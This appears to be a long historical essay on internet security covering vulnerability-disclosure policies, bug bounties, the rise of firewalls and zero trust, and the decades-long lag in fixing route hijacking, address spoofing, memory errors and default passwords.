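| Full disclosure | day 70 | day 0 | 0 | 70 |
| CERT/CC's 45 days | day 70 | day 45 | 15 | 25 |
| Project Zero's 90 days | day 70 | day 70, from the patch | 40 | 0 |

Under non-disclosure, only the researcher and the vendor know about the flaw until day 30. Then criminals learn about it too, and they have 170 days to break into servers whose owners don't know the flaw exists.

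With full disclosure, the vendor, users and attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. A site manager who reads Bugtraq can switch off the affected feature that afternoon, but one who doesn't is exposed for 70 days to anyone who can write an exploit, or to anyone at all if the researcher posted one.

Under the 45-day rule, CERT/CC tells the vendor as soon as is practical. The criminals have the flaw to themselves from day 30 to day 45, when CERT/CC publishes a description without an exploit. For the next 25 days, careful managers can protect themselves, while more attackers work out how to use the flaw. If somebody had noticed the criminals' attacks, CERT/CC would probably have published earlier.

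Under the 90-day rule, the public learns within about a week that a flaw exists, but not what it is. Willis (2025) introduced this early notice so that companies that build on a vendor's software would know a fix was coming. An entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list gives little more than the vendor, the product and the dates. In one, Apple received a report about its macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. In the earlier example, the criminals have 40 days before the patch arrives on day 70. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, so anyone who hasn't installed the patch is in more danger from that day. Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, but under its previous rule it would have waited until day 100.

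Without the criminal group, non-disclosure looks harmless because nobody attacks before the patch, and full disclosure looks worst. The choice between the rules therefore depends heavily on how often attackers find a flaw that someone has already reported. Project Zero regularly sees these "bug collisions" and gives them as the reason for urgency, but the team admits that it can't know for sure when they have happened (Willis, 2020).

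The table also leaves out the people who never install the patch, and Code Red and Slammer did their damage among them.

### Does disclosure speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known attempt to measure how disclosure affects patching. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public and secret flaws. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and publishing immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw, which suggests that a trusted intermediary also helped.

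People don't choose at random which flaws to disclose publicly, which makes the effect of disclosure hard to measure. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, in the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch. One likely reason is that researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the post concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average. A later version of the model put the figure at 63%.

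The published output of the first model seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, even though these figures appear to support them. The model estimates how likely a patch is to appear at any given time, so a positive number means faster patching. The numbers for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, which fits Arora and colleagues' findings. But the average for private disclosure is also positive, at about 0.3, which would mean that vendors patched secret flaws *sooner*. The effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model explains little of the variation. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that the result is fragile than that it is correct.

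Project Zero's own record suggests that vendors began patching faster. The team compared seven years of reports on one vendor's product and found that the vendor had become 40% faster to respond. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero had no comparison group, though, and some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying those other repairs.

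Faster patches also do not necessarily make users safer. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study that followed attackers and defenders for 15 months. In about nine of those months, attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders were installing patches. The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that publicity makes vendors release patches sooner, but gives much less support to the claim that users suffer fewer break-ins as a result.

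### From suspects to colleagues

All these rules work only if a vendor will listen to a stranger who says its product is broken. In the early 1990s, many companies and officials regarded such people as criminals. *Wearing Many Hats*, a history by Goerzen and Coleman based on archives and dozens of interviews, describes how hackers changed this over about ten years. Full disclosure was part of the change, because publishing flaws and negotiating the rules for doing so let hackers show what they could do. The rest came through public relations: hackers staged stunts, worked with journalists and began to speak of hats, where a white hat stays within the law, a black hat does not and a grey hat is somewhere between. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, praises the history's accuracy on his Shostack + Friends Blog.

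As "Weld Pond", Wysopal belonged to the L0pht, a hacker group that supported full disclosure and wrote a password-cracking program that both security staff and intruders used. The group became the first research team at @stake, and within a few years he was writing disclosure rules with Microsoft. Some of his former allies accused him of selling out. Credit for finding a flaw could now help researchers get a job or attract customers, which gave them a reason to cooperate with vendors but also to publish before somebody else did.

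Public credit for reporting a flaw did not pay researchers for the weeks they spent finding it. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a flaw in a common Linux program for $50,000 without knowing whether the price was fair. Two years later he and two colleagues announced "No More Free Bugs" at a security conference. By 2012 a broker quoted $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit. The buyers included government agencies, and an exploit stops being useful to its buyer once the vendor patches the flaw.

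Vendors responded with bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws to them. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) traces the practice from early experiments at companies such as Netscape to the programmes that Google and Meta publicised in the early 2010s. In 2016 the US Department of Defense gave bounties official respectability by inviting hackers to "Hack the Pentagon". Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run programmes for many clients.

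Bounties made reporting normal, but it is still not a secure living. A few researchers earn most of the money, and the great majority get little or nothing. Ellis and Stevens warn in *Bounty Everything* that a badly designed programme lets companies keep releasing unfinished software while workers in insecure jobs around the world find the mistakes. Companies also find the programmes difficult to run. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who manage bounty programmes, and several complained about the number of worthless reports, many copied from automatic scanners. After sorting the reports, a manager had to find out who in the company was responsible for the faulty system and persuade them to fix it. The manager then usually had to negotiate with the researcher over when to make the flaw public, so the old argument about timing continued inside the programmes.

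The law took longest to adjust. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard invoked copyright and computer-crime law against a group that had disclosed flaws in its operating system. In 2005 Cisco took legal action against Michael Lynn over a talk on its routers and had his slides cut from the conference materials. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a restraining order to stop three MIT students from explaining how to put over $600 of credit on a subway ticket. The authority had attached the students' slides to its complaint, and they ended up online.

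In January 2004, a council advising the US president told vendors not to threaten people who reported flaws and recommended that the government review the law. In 2022, nearly thirty years after Bugtraq opened, the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, though this does not stop companies from suing.

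## Why did organisations put firewalls around insecure machines?

A patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, and by the late 1980s large organisations had more machines than they could look after. Around the time of the 1988 worm, AT&T's Bell Laboratories checked 1,300 of its own machines for several known security holes and found at least one hole in more than 300 of them. Cheswick explained in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (1990) that researchers often installed the operating system on a workstation and then forgot about it. Repairing 99% of the 300 would still have left three open to an intruder.

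The same organisations usually had only one or two links to the internet, so guarding the links was much less work than securing every host that a connection exposed. Mogul's *Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways* (1989) called securing all the hosts "no small feat when it involves tens of thousands of poorly-managed workstations". A firewall is a device or program that blocks or relays traffic between networks according to rules. Protecting a private network by controlling the points where it meets outside networks is called perimeter defence.

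### The gateway that kept the worm out

AT&T already had a guarded gateway when the worm struck. For two years a machine called arpa was the company's only official link to the internet. Dave Presotto, who set it up, had turned off the function that passes packets between networks. He had also replaced sendmail, which he thought too complicated and dangerous, and the team had removed the finger service. The worm broke in through those two programs, so it could not infect arpa, and AT&T's internal network escaped infection.

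The company was also lucky that the worm didn't get in through a second, unguarded link to the outside. According to Cheswick, only a few machines at the far end had a record of this link, and their owners shut them down before the worm could cross. Arpa was a weaker barrier than it seemed, because it could open mail connections to the machines inside. If the worm had infected arpa, it could have used those connections to spread further.

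Cheswick therefore designed the next gateway on the assumption that an intruder might take over the machine facing the internet. That machine held nothing secret, and a private link joined it to a second machine inside. The inner machine offered it only three services: a connection to an approved mail program, a login for callers who passed a test with a calculator-sized password device, and a place to send its logs. This arrangement slowed file transfers, which ran through the inner machine at roughly a sixth of the speed the outer machine could manage alone.

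Neither gateway made the machines inside any safer. Cheswick wrote that arpa's protection had left them untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". His team kept scanning internal machines for holes, pestering their administrators, and watching for new links that bypassed the gateway.

### Packet filters

The cheapest kind of firewall is a packet filter, which usually runs on the router, or gateway, that a site already needs for its internet connection. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and receiver, as well as port numbers that identify the programs at each end. Mail normally uses port 25, for example, and the remote-login service Telnet uses port 23. The filter checks these details against a list of rules in order and applies the first that matches.

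Suppose a company wants to receive mail on one machine, let its staff open connections to the outside, and block everything else. Its filter can identify the first packet of a TCP connection because it lacks the acknowledgement mark that almost every later packet carries. The rules below cover packets arriving from the internet and simplify examples in Cheswick and Bellovin's *Firewall Gateways* (1994).

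| Rule | Packet | Decision | What the rule cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sender's address belongs to the company | Block | A forged address from anywhere else |
| 2 | Going to the mail machine, port 25 | Allow | What the message contains |
| 3 | Going to any inside machine, with the acknowledgement mark | Allow | Whether anyone inside opened the connection |
| 4 | Anything else | Block | Whether the caller is an intruder or a travelling employee |

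Now three packets arrive:

- **A forged login.** The first packet asks a workstation for a login without a password and gives the address of another company machine as its sender. This is the trick Morris described in 1985. The packet came in on the outside line, so the address must be false, and rule 1 blocks it. Some early routers could not apply this rule because they did not check which line a packet had arrived on.
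- **A harmful e-mail.** The second packet is going to port 25 on the mail machine and carries part of a message written to exploit a flaw in the mail program. Rule 1 does not match and rule 2 lets it in.
- **A false reply.** The third packet is going to a workstation and has the acknowledgement mark, although nobody at the company has contacted the sender. Rule 3 lets it in because the filter keeps no record of earlier packets.

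The workstation should discard the false reply. But as Ingham and Forrest explain in *Network Firewalls*, outsiders could use such packets to map the inside network or attack bugs in a machine's network software. Later filters blocked false replies by recording which connections were open.

Writing correct firewall rules was difficult. To let staff send mail, an administrator might allow all traffic between inside machines and port 25 on outside machines. Cheswick and Bellovin warn that this rule "seems simple and obvious" but is wrong. Attackers could choose which port their own machines sent from, so they could use port 25 to reach any program on any inside machine.

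Port numbers are also only a convention, so a service can move to another port if its usual one is blocked. In *firewalls and fairy tales*, Darmohray describes a university administrator who blocked incoming Telnet. The students moved the service to other ports and published a list of them.

### Circuit relays and application proxies

With a circuit relay, an employee's program connects to the gateway and requests a connection to an outside machine. The gateway opens its own connection to that machine and copies data, rather than forwarding packets, between the two connections until the session ends. Packets with forged addresses cannot reach the employee's workstation, because only the gateway exchanges packets with the outside.

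The relay does not examine the data it copies, so a harmful file can pass through. But it keeps a log, which helped AT&T when intruders spent over a month collecting passwords at a popular outside site. A quick search found the one employee who had used that site.

Relays usually needed modified programs on every workstation. SOCKS, a relay that David Koblas wrote for the computer maker MIPS, became public in 1992. Darmohray considers the extra software reasonable for MIPS's small, uniform network but thinks it could be unmanageable on a large one with many kinds of computer.

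An application proxy is a relay written for one particular service, so it can check what the user is doing. Wack and Carnahan (1994), in *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, a guide from NIST, describe how an outside user reaches an inside machine. For file transfer it works like this:

1. The user connects to the gateway and names the inside machine.
2. The gateway checks the user's address against its list.
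3. The user may have to prove their identity, for instance with a device that produces a new password for every login.
4. The proxy opens a second connection, to the inside machine.
5. The proxy relays the session but can refuse particular commands, such as the one that stores a file.
6. The gateway logs the connection.

A packet filter could only have allowed or blocked the whole service. A proxy gives finer control, but somebody has to write one for each service, and in the late 1990s new services appeared faster than vendors could write proxies.

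A proxy also checks only what its author thought of checking. In 1993 researchers found that certain header lines in an e-mail could trigger a flaw in sendmail. AT&T's firewall relayed mail through its own program, which barely examined header lines and so would have passed the harmful ones to internal machines running sendmail.

### From a laboratory tool to a government recommendation

Mogul worked for the computer maker Digital (DEC), and his March 1989 paper described a packet filter for Unix gateways. The gateway passed each packet's header to a separate program, screend, which looked up the rules in a text file. This handover delayed each packet by about a millisecond. A manager could change the rules by editing the file and restarting screend. Ingham and Forrest say that packet filtering for security began with this paper, but Mogul himself wrote that most commercial gateways, including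 those from Proteon and Cisco, could already screen packets. His software made it easier to experiment with rules, and it ran on the Unix machines that many sites already used as gateways.

Digital started selling firewalls almost by accident. Marcus Ranum, who worked in a sales support office, had built a gateway modelled on the company's main one, running an early version of screend. He did not want to give people accounts on it, so he wrote a file-transfer proxy over the Christmas holidays. Ranum and Avolio recall that a salesman then sold a copy of it to a very large customer, which Ranum had to build.

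Digital delivered that first system to a chemical company on 13 June 1991. It had no name until Ranum wrote the manual and borrowed "SEAL", short for Secure External Access Link, from colleagues in Palo Alto. Cheswick and Bellovin cite a 1992 document by Ranum as their source on SEAL. Some accounts date the product to 1992 instead of 1991, probably because they use the document's publication date instead of the delivery date.

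Ranum and his manager, Frederick Avolio, moved to Trusted Information Systems (TIS), where ARPA paid for research on firewalls. The work included connecting the White House to the internet. On 1 October 1993 TIS released the resulting toolkit for free, with its source code. *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) describes it as a set of modules that sites could use together or combine with other firewall components. More than 50,000 people eventually downloaded it.

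NIST's guide followed in December 1994 and strongly recommended firewalls. It called them "highly effective" but said there were "no firm statistics" on the risk to internet sites. The recommendation therefore rested on experience and on the argument that the more hosts a site has, the less able it is to keep each one secure.

Firewalls went from Mogul's paper to a government recommendation in under six years. They could spread quickly because an organisation could install one without waiting for vendors to fix their software or for other sites to change anything.

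### "Too lazy to beef up their host security"

Many engineers disliked firewalls because they broke with the internet's cooperative habits. In July 1992 a newcomer asked an online discussion group why he could detect a distant machine but not connect to it (Bixby, 1992, *ping works, but ftp/telnet get "no route to host"*). John Ioannidis of Columbia University replied that the site was running a firewall because its staff were "too lazy to beef up their host security". He added that David Clark, who had ranked the internet's design goals, had recently told a meeting that firewalls essentially destroyed the purpose of having an internet.

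People who ran firewalls objected to the word "lazy". Gary Heston, an administrator at SCI Systems, said that sites with firewalls probably had too few staff to maintain every host, or no control over some of them. Steve Dyer had opposed firewalls too, until an intruder broke into a group of Sun workstations that he looked after as a volunteer. He pointed out that a researcher who has just unpacked a new computer will not work through the 30 latest patches and check whether number 8 conflicts with number 1. Bellovin did not want to run a firewall either. He thought he might be able to keep his own machine secure, but he knew he could not secure the tens of thousands on AT&T's internal networks.

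The understaffed sites had the stronger argument, since Ioannidis did not say who would do the work. Leaving a network open also affected other people. Cheswick and Bellovin reported that 90% of the break-in attempts they saw came from open communities such as universities.

The second part of the objection was that a firewall would encourage neglect. Clark and other leading engineers discussed this at a workshop in February 1994. The workshop's report (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994), quoted in Spencer and Pizio's *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (2023), included the concern that firewalls "foster a false sense of security" and lead to lax security behind them. The report also described firewalls as a reaction to the difficulty of configuring large numbers of hosts. Bellovin (1994), in *Security Concerns for IPng*, agreed that firewalls made up for failings in software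 engineering and system administration, and did not expect them to go away soon.

It is hard to say whether firewalls made the neglect worse. Ingham and Forrest observe that many organisations deliberately left the machines behind their firewalls unsecured, which might have been sensible if the money did more good at the gateway. AT&T's 300 vulnerable machines were already behind a gateway when the company checked them, so their owners may have been relying on its protection, or may have been as careless as everyone else.

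### When work moved outside the wall

A perimeter works best when an organisation's people and machines are inside it and strangers are outside. By the early 2000s, this no longer described large companies well. Staff worked from home and carried laptops between networks. Suppliers and partners needed access to a company's internal systems, and its employees needed access to theirs.

In *De-perimeterisation*, Simmonds (2004) argued against the perimeter from his experience as head of information security at the chemical company ICI. Companies let web and e-mail traffic through their firewalls, so most attacks could get through the same way. Encrypted traffic was worse, because the firewall could not inspect it. Simmonds cited a survey that found ineffective antivirus software on 30% of PCs at any given time. A single PC infected with the Blaster worm was enough to start an outbreak inside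 the company network.

The firewall rules had also become unmanageable. At the drug company AstraZeneca, Simmonds had about 137,000 active addresses inside the perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented rules. Any of those rules might leave a hole, but deleting one might cut off a business partner.

Simmonds belonged to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs named after the biblical city whose walls fell. They had been meeting informally since summer 2003 and officially founded the group in January 2004, according to Howells in *World without frontiers*. Members wanted to put protection closer to whatever was valuable. Simmonds compared a company's network to a £100,000 armoured truck and asked why the company did not buy a £10,000 container that protected the money itself. As large customers, the members hoped to persuade vendors to build the encryption and identity checks they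 needed.

The Jericho Forum (2007) declared that the loss of the perimeter "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". Companies were slower to act than this suggests. Simmonds's slides had sketched four phases of change between 2004 and 2008, but four years into the forum's campaign, Information Age judged real progress to be slow (*The Jericho Forum's demolition framework*). Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, which hosted the forum, announced that the forum had accomplished its mission and would close. They pointed to cloud computing and to employees using their own devices at work. Their evidence shows that the old boundary had become blurred, but not that companies had replaced it with something safer.

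The replacement that caught on was zero trust, which checks every request, including those from inside the network. John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester Research, introduced the name in his 2010 paper *No more chewy centers*. He presented the hard shell and soft centre as something security staff had wanted, but Spencer and Pizio point out that Cheswick had meant the phrase as a warning. They also find little in Kindervag's papers that the Jericho Forum had not already said, but the new name gave vendors something to sell.

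Google built an early large-scale version called BeyondCorp after attackers broke into its corporate network in 2009. It began publishing the design in 2014. When an employee opens an internal application, a proxy checks who they are and whether the company recognises their device. The checks are the same in a Google office as in a café. The proxy descends from the application proxies of the early 1990s, but it protects individual applications instead of the edge of the whole network.

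In 2020 NIST published a standard definition of zero trust in its Special Publication 800-207, which credits both the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. In May 2021, 31 years after Cheswick described the soft centre, President Biden gave US federal agencies 60 days to plan their move to zero trust.

### Break-ins through the firewall itself

A firewall is also a computer, and its software can have flaws. By 1994 Cheswick and Bellovin had heard of at least two vendor faults that compromised packet filters. Wack and Carnahan conceded that a firewall concentrates security in one place, so an intruder who took it over could do great damage to poorly protected machines behind it. They answered that spreading security across many machines gives intruders more weaknesses to find.

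That answer depends on the firewall being much harder to break into than an ordinary host. Cheswick had tried to ensure this by removing every program the gateway did not need. Vendors of commercial firewalls instead added virus scanning, web filtering and virtual private networks (VPNs), which give staff an encrypted connection from outside. A VPN has to answer connection attempts from anywhere on the internet, so anyone may be able to exploit a flaw in it.

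Attackers also target firewalls themselves. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that VPNs and devices at the network's edge, such as firewalls, were the target in 22% of the breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 3% a year earlier. These are shares of the breaches Verizon studied, so they don't measure the risk to a typical firewall. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws Verizon tracked during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Firewalls had spared administrators from having to patch thousands of machines quickly, but many organisations were also slow to patch the firewalls.

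## Which known weaknesses took decades to repair?

Many of the early internet's weaknesses had no fix that an organisation could install on its own, the way it could install a firewall. Networks accepted whatever routes their neighbours announced, anyone could forge the source address on a packet, programs wrote data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and machines shipped with widely known passwords. Engineers had publicly described all four problems by 1989, and all four still exist.

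Institutional lag is the time between a danger becoming known and a working institution or repair being widely in place. Three facts help to measure it: when somebody publicly described the weakness, when a workable repair first existed, and how far that repair had spread by 2025 or 2026.

### Routes that nobody checked

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass this information on. The first version of BGP came out in June 1989, two months after Bellovin warned that hostile machines could supply false routes. That version of BGP gave networks no way to check whether what their neighbours told them was true.

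On 25 April 1997, a customer sent a small internet provider about 23,000 routes. In *7007 Explanation and Apology*, Bono (1997), the provider's director of network services, admitted that the company should have filtered them. Its router, on network number 7007, then split the routes into smaller blocks and erased the record of where they had come from, for reasons Bono could not explain. This made network 7007 appear to be the home of addresses all over the internet. Routers prefer the route to the smallest block that contains an address, so they sent the traffic there. Bono's staff cut the connection after 15 minutes and had unplugged everything half an hour later, but the false routes kept circulating between other networks for hours.

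Network operators understood what had happened. Van Allen (1997), in *RE: Wow, AS7007!*, wrote that "nearly anyone with a BGP router in hand" could wreck the global routing tables. Another operator bet that somebody would patch the hole "real soon", and Thibaudeau, of the carrier Teleglobe Canada, replied, "Time will tell." Teleglobe already filtered its customers' announcements against a public registry of routes, in which AS7007 had no entries. A partial repair therefore existed in 1997, but it depended on accurate registries and on every provider filtering its customers' announcements.

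A year later, on 19 May 1998, the seven members of L0pht, Wysopal's hacker group, testified at what the National Security Archive (2019) calls the US Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. The committee's chairman asked whether they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Peiter Zatko, who testified as "Mudge", answered that one of them could do it with a few packets. He described cutting the major carriers off from each other but did not name the protocol (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-609*). Timberg (2015), in the Washington Post, identifies it as BGP. L0pht never demonstrated the attack, but network 7007 had already caused hours of disruption by accident.

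In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to 256 of its addresses. Its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing those addresses as part of a block of 1,024, so routers used Pakistan Telecom's route to the smaller block, and YouTube was unreachable from much of the internet for about two hours.

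The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose main standards date from 2012, gave networks a workable way to check such announcements. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it and the smallest piece that may be announced. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the routes they receive. YouTube's statement would have named its own network and the block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom's announcement had the wrong network and too small a block, so any network that checked would have discarded it. The same check would have caught network 7007's announcements, because they falsely listed it as the origin of every route.

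RPKI does not catch an attacker who names the right origin but lies about the path to it. A newer kind of record, in which a network lists its providers, is meant to help catch these attacks. About 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

APNIC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Its *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of the world's routes under IPv4, the older and more common address system, matched a signed statement. Another 37.7% had no statement, and 2.0% contradicted one. But only 26.6% of APNIC's test locations were on networks that discard contradicted routes. Signing is easy and carries little risk, whereas a network that starts filtering may cut off legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake in a statement. APNIC's *Securing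 Indonesia's Internet* (2025) describes how signed coverage in Indonesia rose from 66% to 90% in three months of 2025. Filtering there had reached only about 22%.

The 26.6% understates the protection because a few very large networks carry traffic for everyone else. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found that contradicted routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. LACNIC's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes this mostly to the biggest backbone providers, which refuse to pass such routes on.

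### Forged source addresses

Morris's 1985 attack used a forged address to log in, but later attackers found they could also use one to multiply traffic. They send a server a small query with the victim's address as the sender, and the server sends its much larger answer to the victim. In 2018 an attack of this kind hit the software site GitHub with 1.35 trillion bits a second.

An internet provider knows which addresses it has given its customers, so it can discard outgoing packets that carry any other source address. Engineers recommended this in an RFC in January 1998 and reissued the advice as a "best current practice" in May 2000.

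Checking whether a network follows the advice is hard, because someone inside it has to try sending forged packets out. CAIDA, a San Diego research centre that measures the internet, gives volunteers a program that does this. The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate from these tests that about 25% of networks allowed forgery. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, again found that at least a quarter did. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* listed 777 networks that volunteers had tested over the past year without interference from a home router's address translation. Of these, 202 (26%) allowed at least some forgery. The volunteers change from year to year, so small differences mean little, but the figures show no sign of progress in thirteen years.

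*SAV Deployment Status* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, gives a far worse figure, finding no outbound filtering on 85.8% of 2,648 networks under IPv4. Part of the gap comes from the method. An earlier version of the draft, *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), explains that one of the remote tests relies on faulty devices that send out forged packets. If no packet arrives, the network may be filtering or may simply have no such device, so the test can identify only networks that don't filter. CAIDA's figure of about a quarter is probably closer to the truth, although people who volunteer to test their networks may be more careful than most.

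Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private e-mails to persuade networks that had failed the test to make repairs. Repairs did not slow down when the e-mails stopped, which suggests that the e-mails had no effect. Naming networks on operators' public mailing lists worked somewhat better. In Brazil the share of failing networks that made a repair rose from 21% in the year before to 31% in the year after, and in the United States it rose from 16% to 24%. Even so, the project found more than twelve times as many unrepaired blocks of addresses as repaired ones.

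Pledges may have done less. Network operators that join MANRS, a scheme the Internet Society launched in 2014, commit to good routing practice. Luckie and colleagues found that members were no more likely than others to block forged packets. In 2025, however, Wang and colleagues found that 29.1% of members filtered at least partly, compared with 19.6% of other networks. Careful operators are more likely to join, so the difference does not show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

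### Memory errors

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a program that copied data without properly checking addresses. A user could overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. The 1988 worm exploited the same kind of error in the finger service, which was written in C, the main language of Unix. C lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it.

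In 1999 Rauch thought that programmers were learning to avoid these mistakes. Twenty years later, Microsoft reported that memory errors made up about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year. In 2020 Google reported the same share for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Both companies employed expert programmers and could train them, so education was not enough to prevent these errors.

A better repair is a programming language that prevents the error. Java offered this in 1995 for ordinary applications, but operating systems and browsers needed more speed and finer control over memory than it provided. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in May 2015, checks most uses of memory before the program runs, so the program loses little speed.

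Google switched much of the new code in its Android phone system to Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to under 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Its engineers explain that memory errors are concentrated in new and recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. If programmers stop adding new errors, the total drops quickly. However, Android is one product whose owner controls the code, and no comparable figure exists for software as a whole.

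### Default passwords

Manufacturers used to ship many machines with the same password, which anyone could look up in the manual. In 1988, Clifford Stoll, who ran computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, described how an intruder had entered machines through accounts that still had their factory passwords. Manufacturers can fix this without new technology by giving each machine its own password or making the buyer choose one. Yet according to Timberg, Zatko announced at a hacker conference in 1997 that 700 users of one network all had the password "CHANGEME".

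In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 well-known username and password combinations. It took over hundreds of thousands of devices, and its operators used them to flood targets with traffic. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that translated website names into addresses, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of the day. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice.

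Legislators then required changes that manufacturers had not made on their own. Since January 2020 California has required many connected devices to have either a unique password or a step that makes the owner set one. Britain banned universal default passwords on consumer devices from 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings from December 2027. These laws apply to devices on sale, so a camera bought in 2015 can stay online with its old password for as long as its owner keeps it.

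### Adding up the years

| Weakness | Described | Workable repair | Spread by 2025–26 | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False routes | 1989 | 2012 | 60% of IPv4 routes signed; about 27% of test points filter | 23 + 14 = 37 years |
| Forged addresses | 1985 | 1998 | 26% of volunteer-tested networks still allow some forgery | 13 + 28 = 41 years |
| Memory errors | 1972 | 2015 | Under 20% of Android's flaws, from 76% in 2019; no overall figure | 43 + 11 = 54 years |
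| Default passwords | 1988 | 1988 | Illegal on new consumer devices in some places; no count of old ones | 0 + 38 = 38 years |

Each total is the number of years people waited for a workable repair plus the number of years from then until 2026. These totals are minimums because none of the repairs is complete.

Dating a "workable" repair is partly a matter of judgement. Some programming languages already checked for memory errors in the 1960s, and Teleglobe was filtering routes by hand in 1997. If those count as workable repairs, nearly all of the lag on memory errors and most of the lag on routes came after a repair existed. That is already true of forged addresses and default passwords. In at least two of the four cases, and arguably in all of them, the main delay was in getting people to use what engineers had already worked out.

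### Who pays and who benefits

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He began with fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud, because they bore the losses and so had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson concluded that a system is likely to have trouble when the people who could protect it are not the people who suffer when it fails.

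Economists call a side effect that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. As an invented example, suppose that filtering forged packets would cost a provider $10,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of damage to the internet as a whole. The world would gain $90,000 overall, but the provider would spend $10,000 to save itself and its customers $1,000. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mismatch, in which the operator pays for filtering and the rest of the internet benefits. Anderson quotes a similar example from the economist Hal Varian. People might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Fifteen years later, the owners of the cameras that Mirai infected were in the same position.

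Software companies had reasons to leave flaws in their products. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first company to win a large market may keep it. Anderson thought it was therefore rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Zatko had told the senators in 1998 that insecure software was cheaper to sell and that its makers carried no liability. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued the router maker D-Link in 2017 over insecure products, a judge rejected part of the case because the commission had not shown enough harm to consumers. D-Link settled two years later.

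RPKI took so long less because of incentives than because networks depended on each other to adopt it. Signing a route protects nobody until other networks check signatures, and checking is pointless until other networks have signed. *Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore, 2008) describes how a useful technology may never get started because everyone waits for others to go first. It contrasts secure routing with SSH, a program for encrypted remote logins, which spread one company at a time because each company could benefit at once from using it between its own machines.

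Old equipment also slows repairs, because replacing it costs money and may break something that works. New equipment does not always help, since most network equipment does not filter forged packets by default. Operators told Luckie and colleagues that they thought they had blocked these packets everywhere until an upgrade opened a gap.

### Why web encryption spread

In 1995, 19 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, the browser company Netscape released a workable way to encrypt web pages. In 2015, by Google's figures, Chrome users still loaded only 30% to 45% of pages over encrypted connections. The share reached 95% to 99% by about 2020, 25 years after Netscape's release.

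Like SSH, web encryption protected a site that adopted it even if other sites didn't. Browsers already supported it, so from the beginning a shop could protect its customers' card numbers as soon as it encrypted its pages. For two decades, though, it was mainly adopted by shops, banks and others with something obvious to protect. The owner of an ordinary site had to buy a certificate proving that the site was genuine, install it, and remember to renew it.

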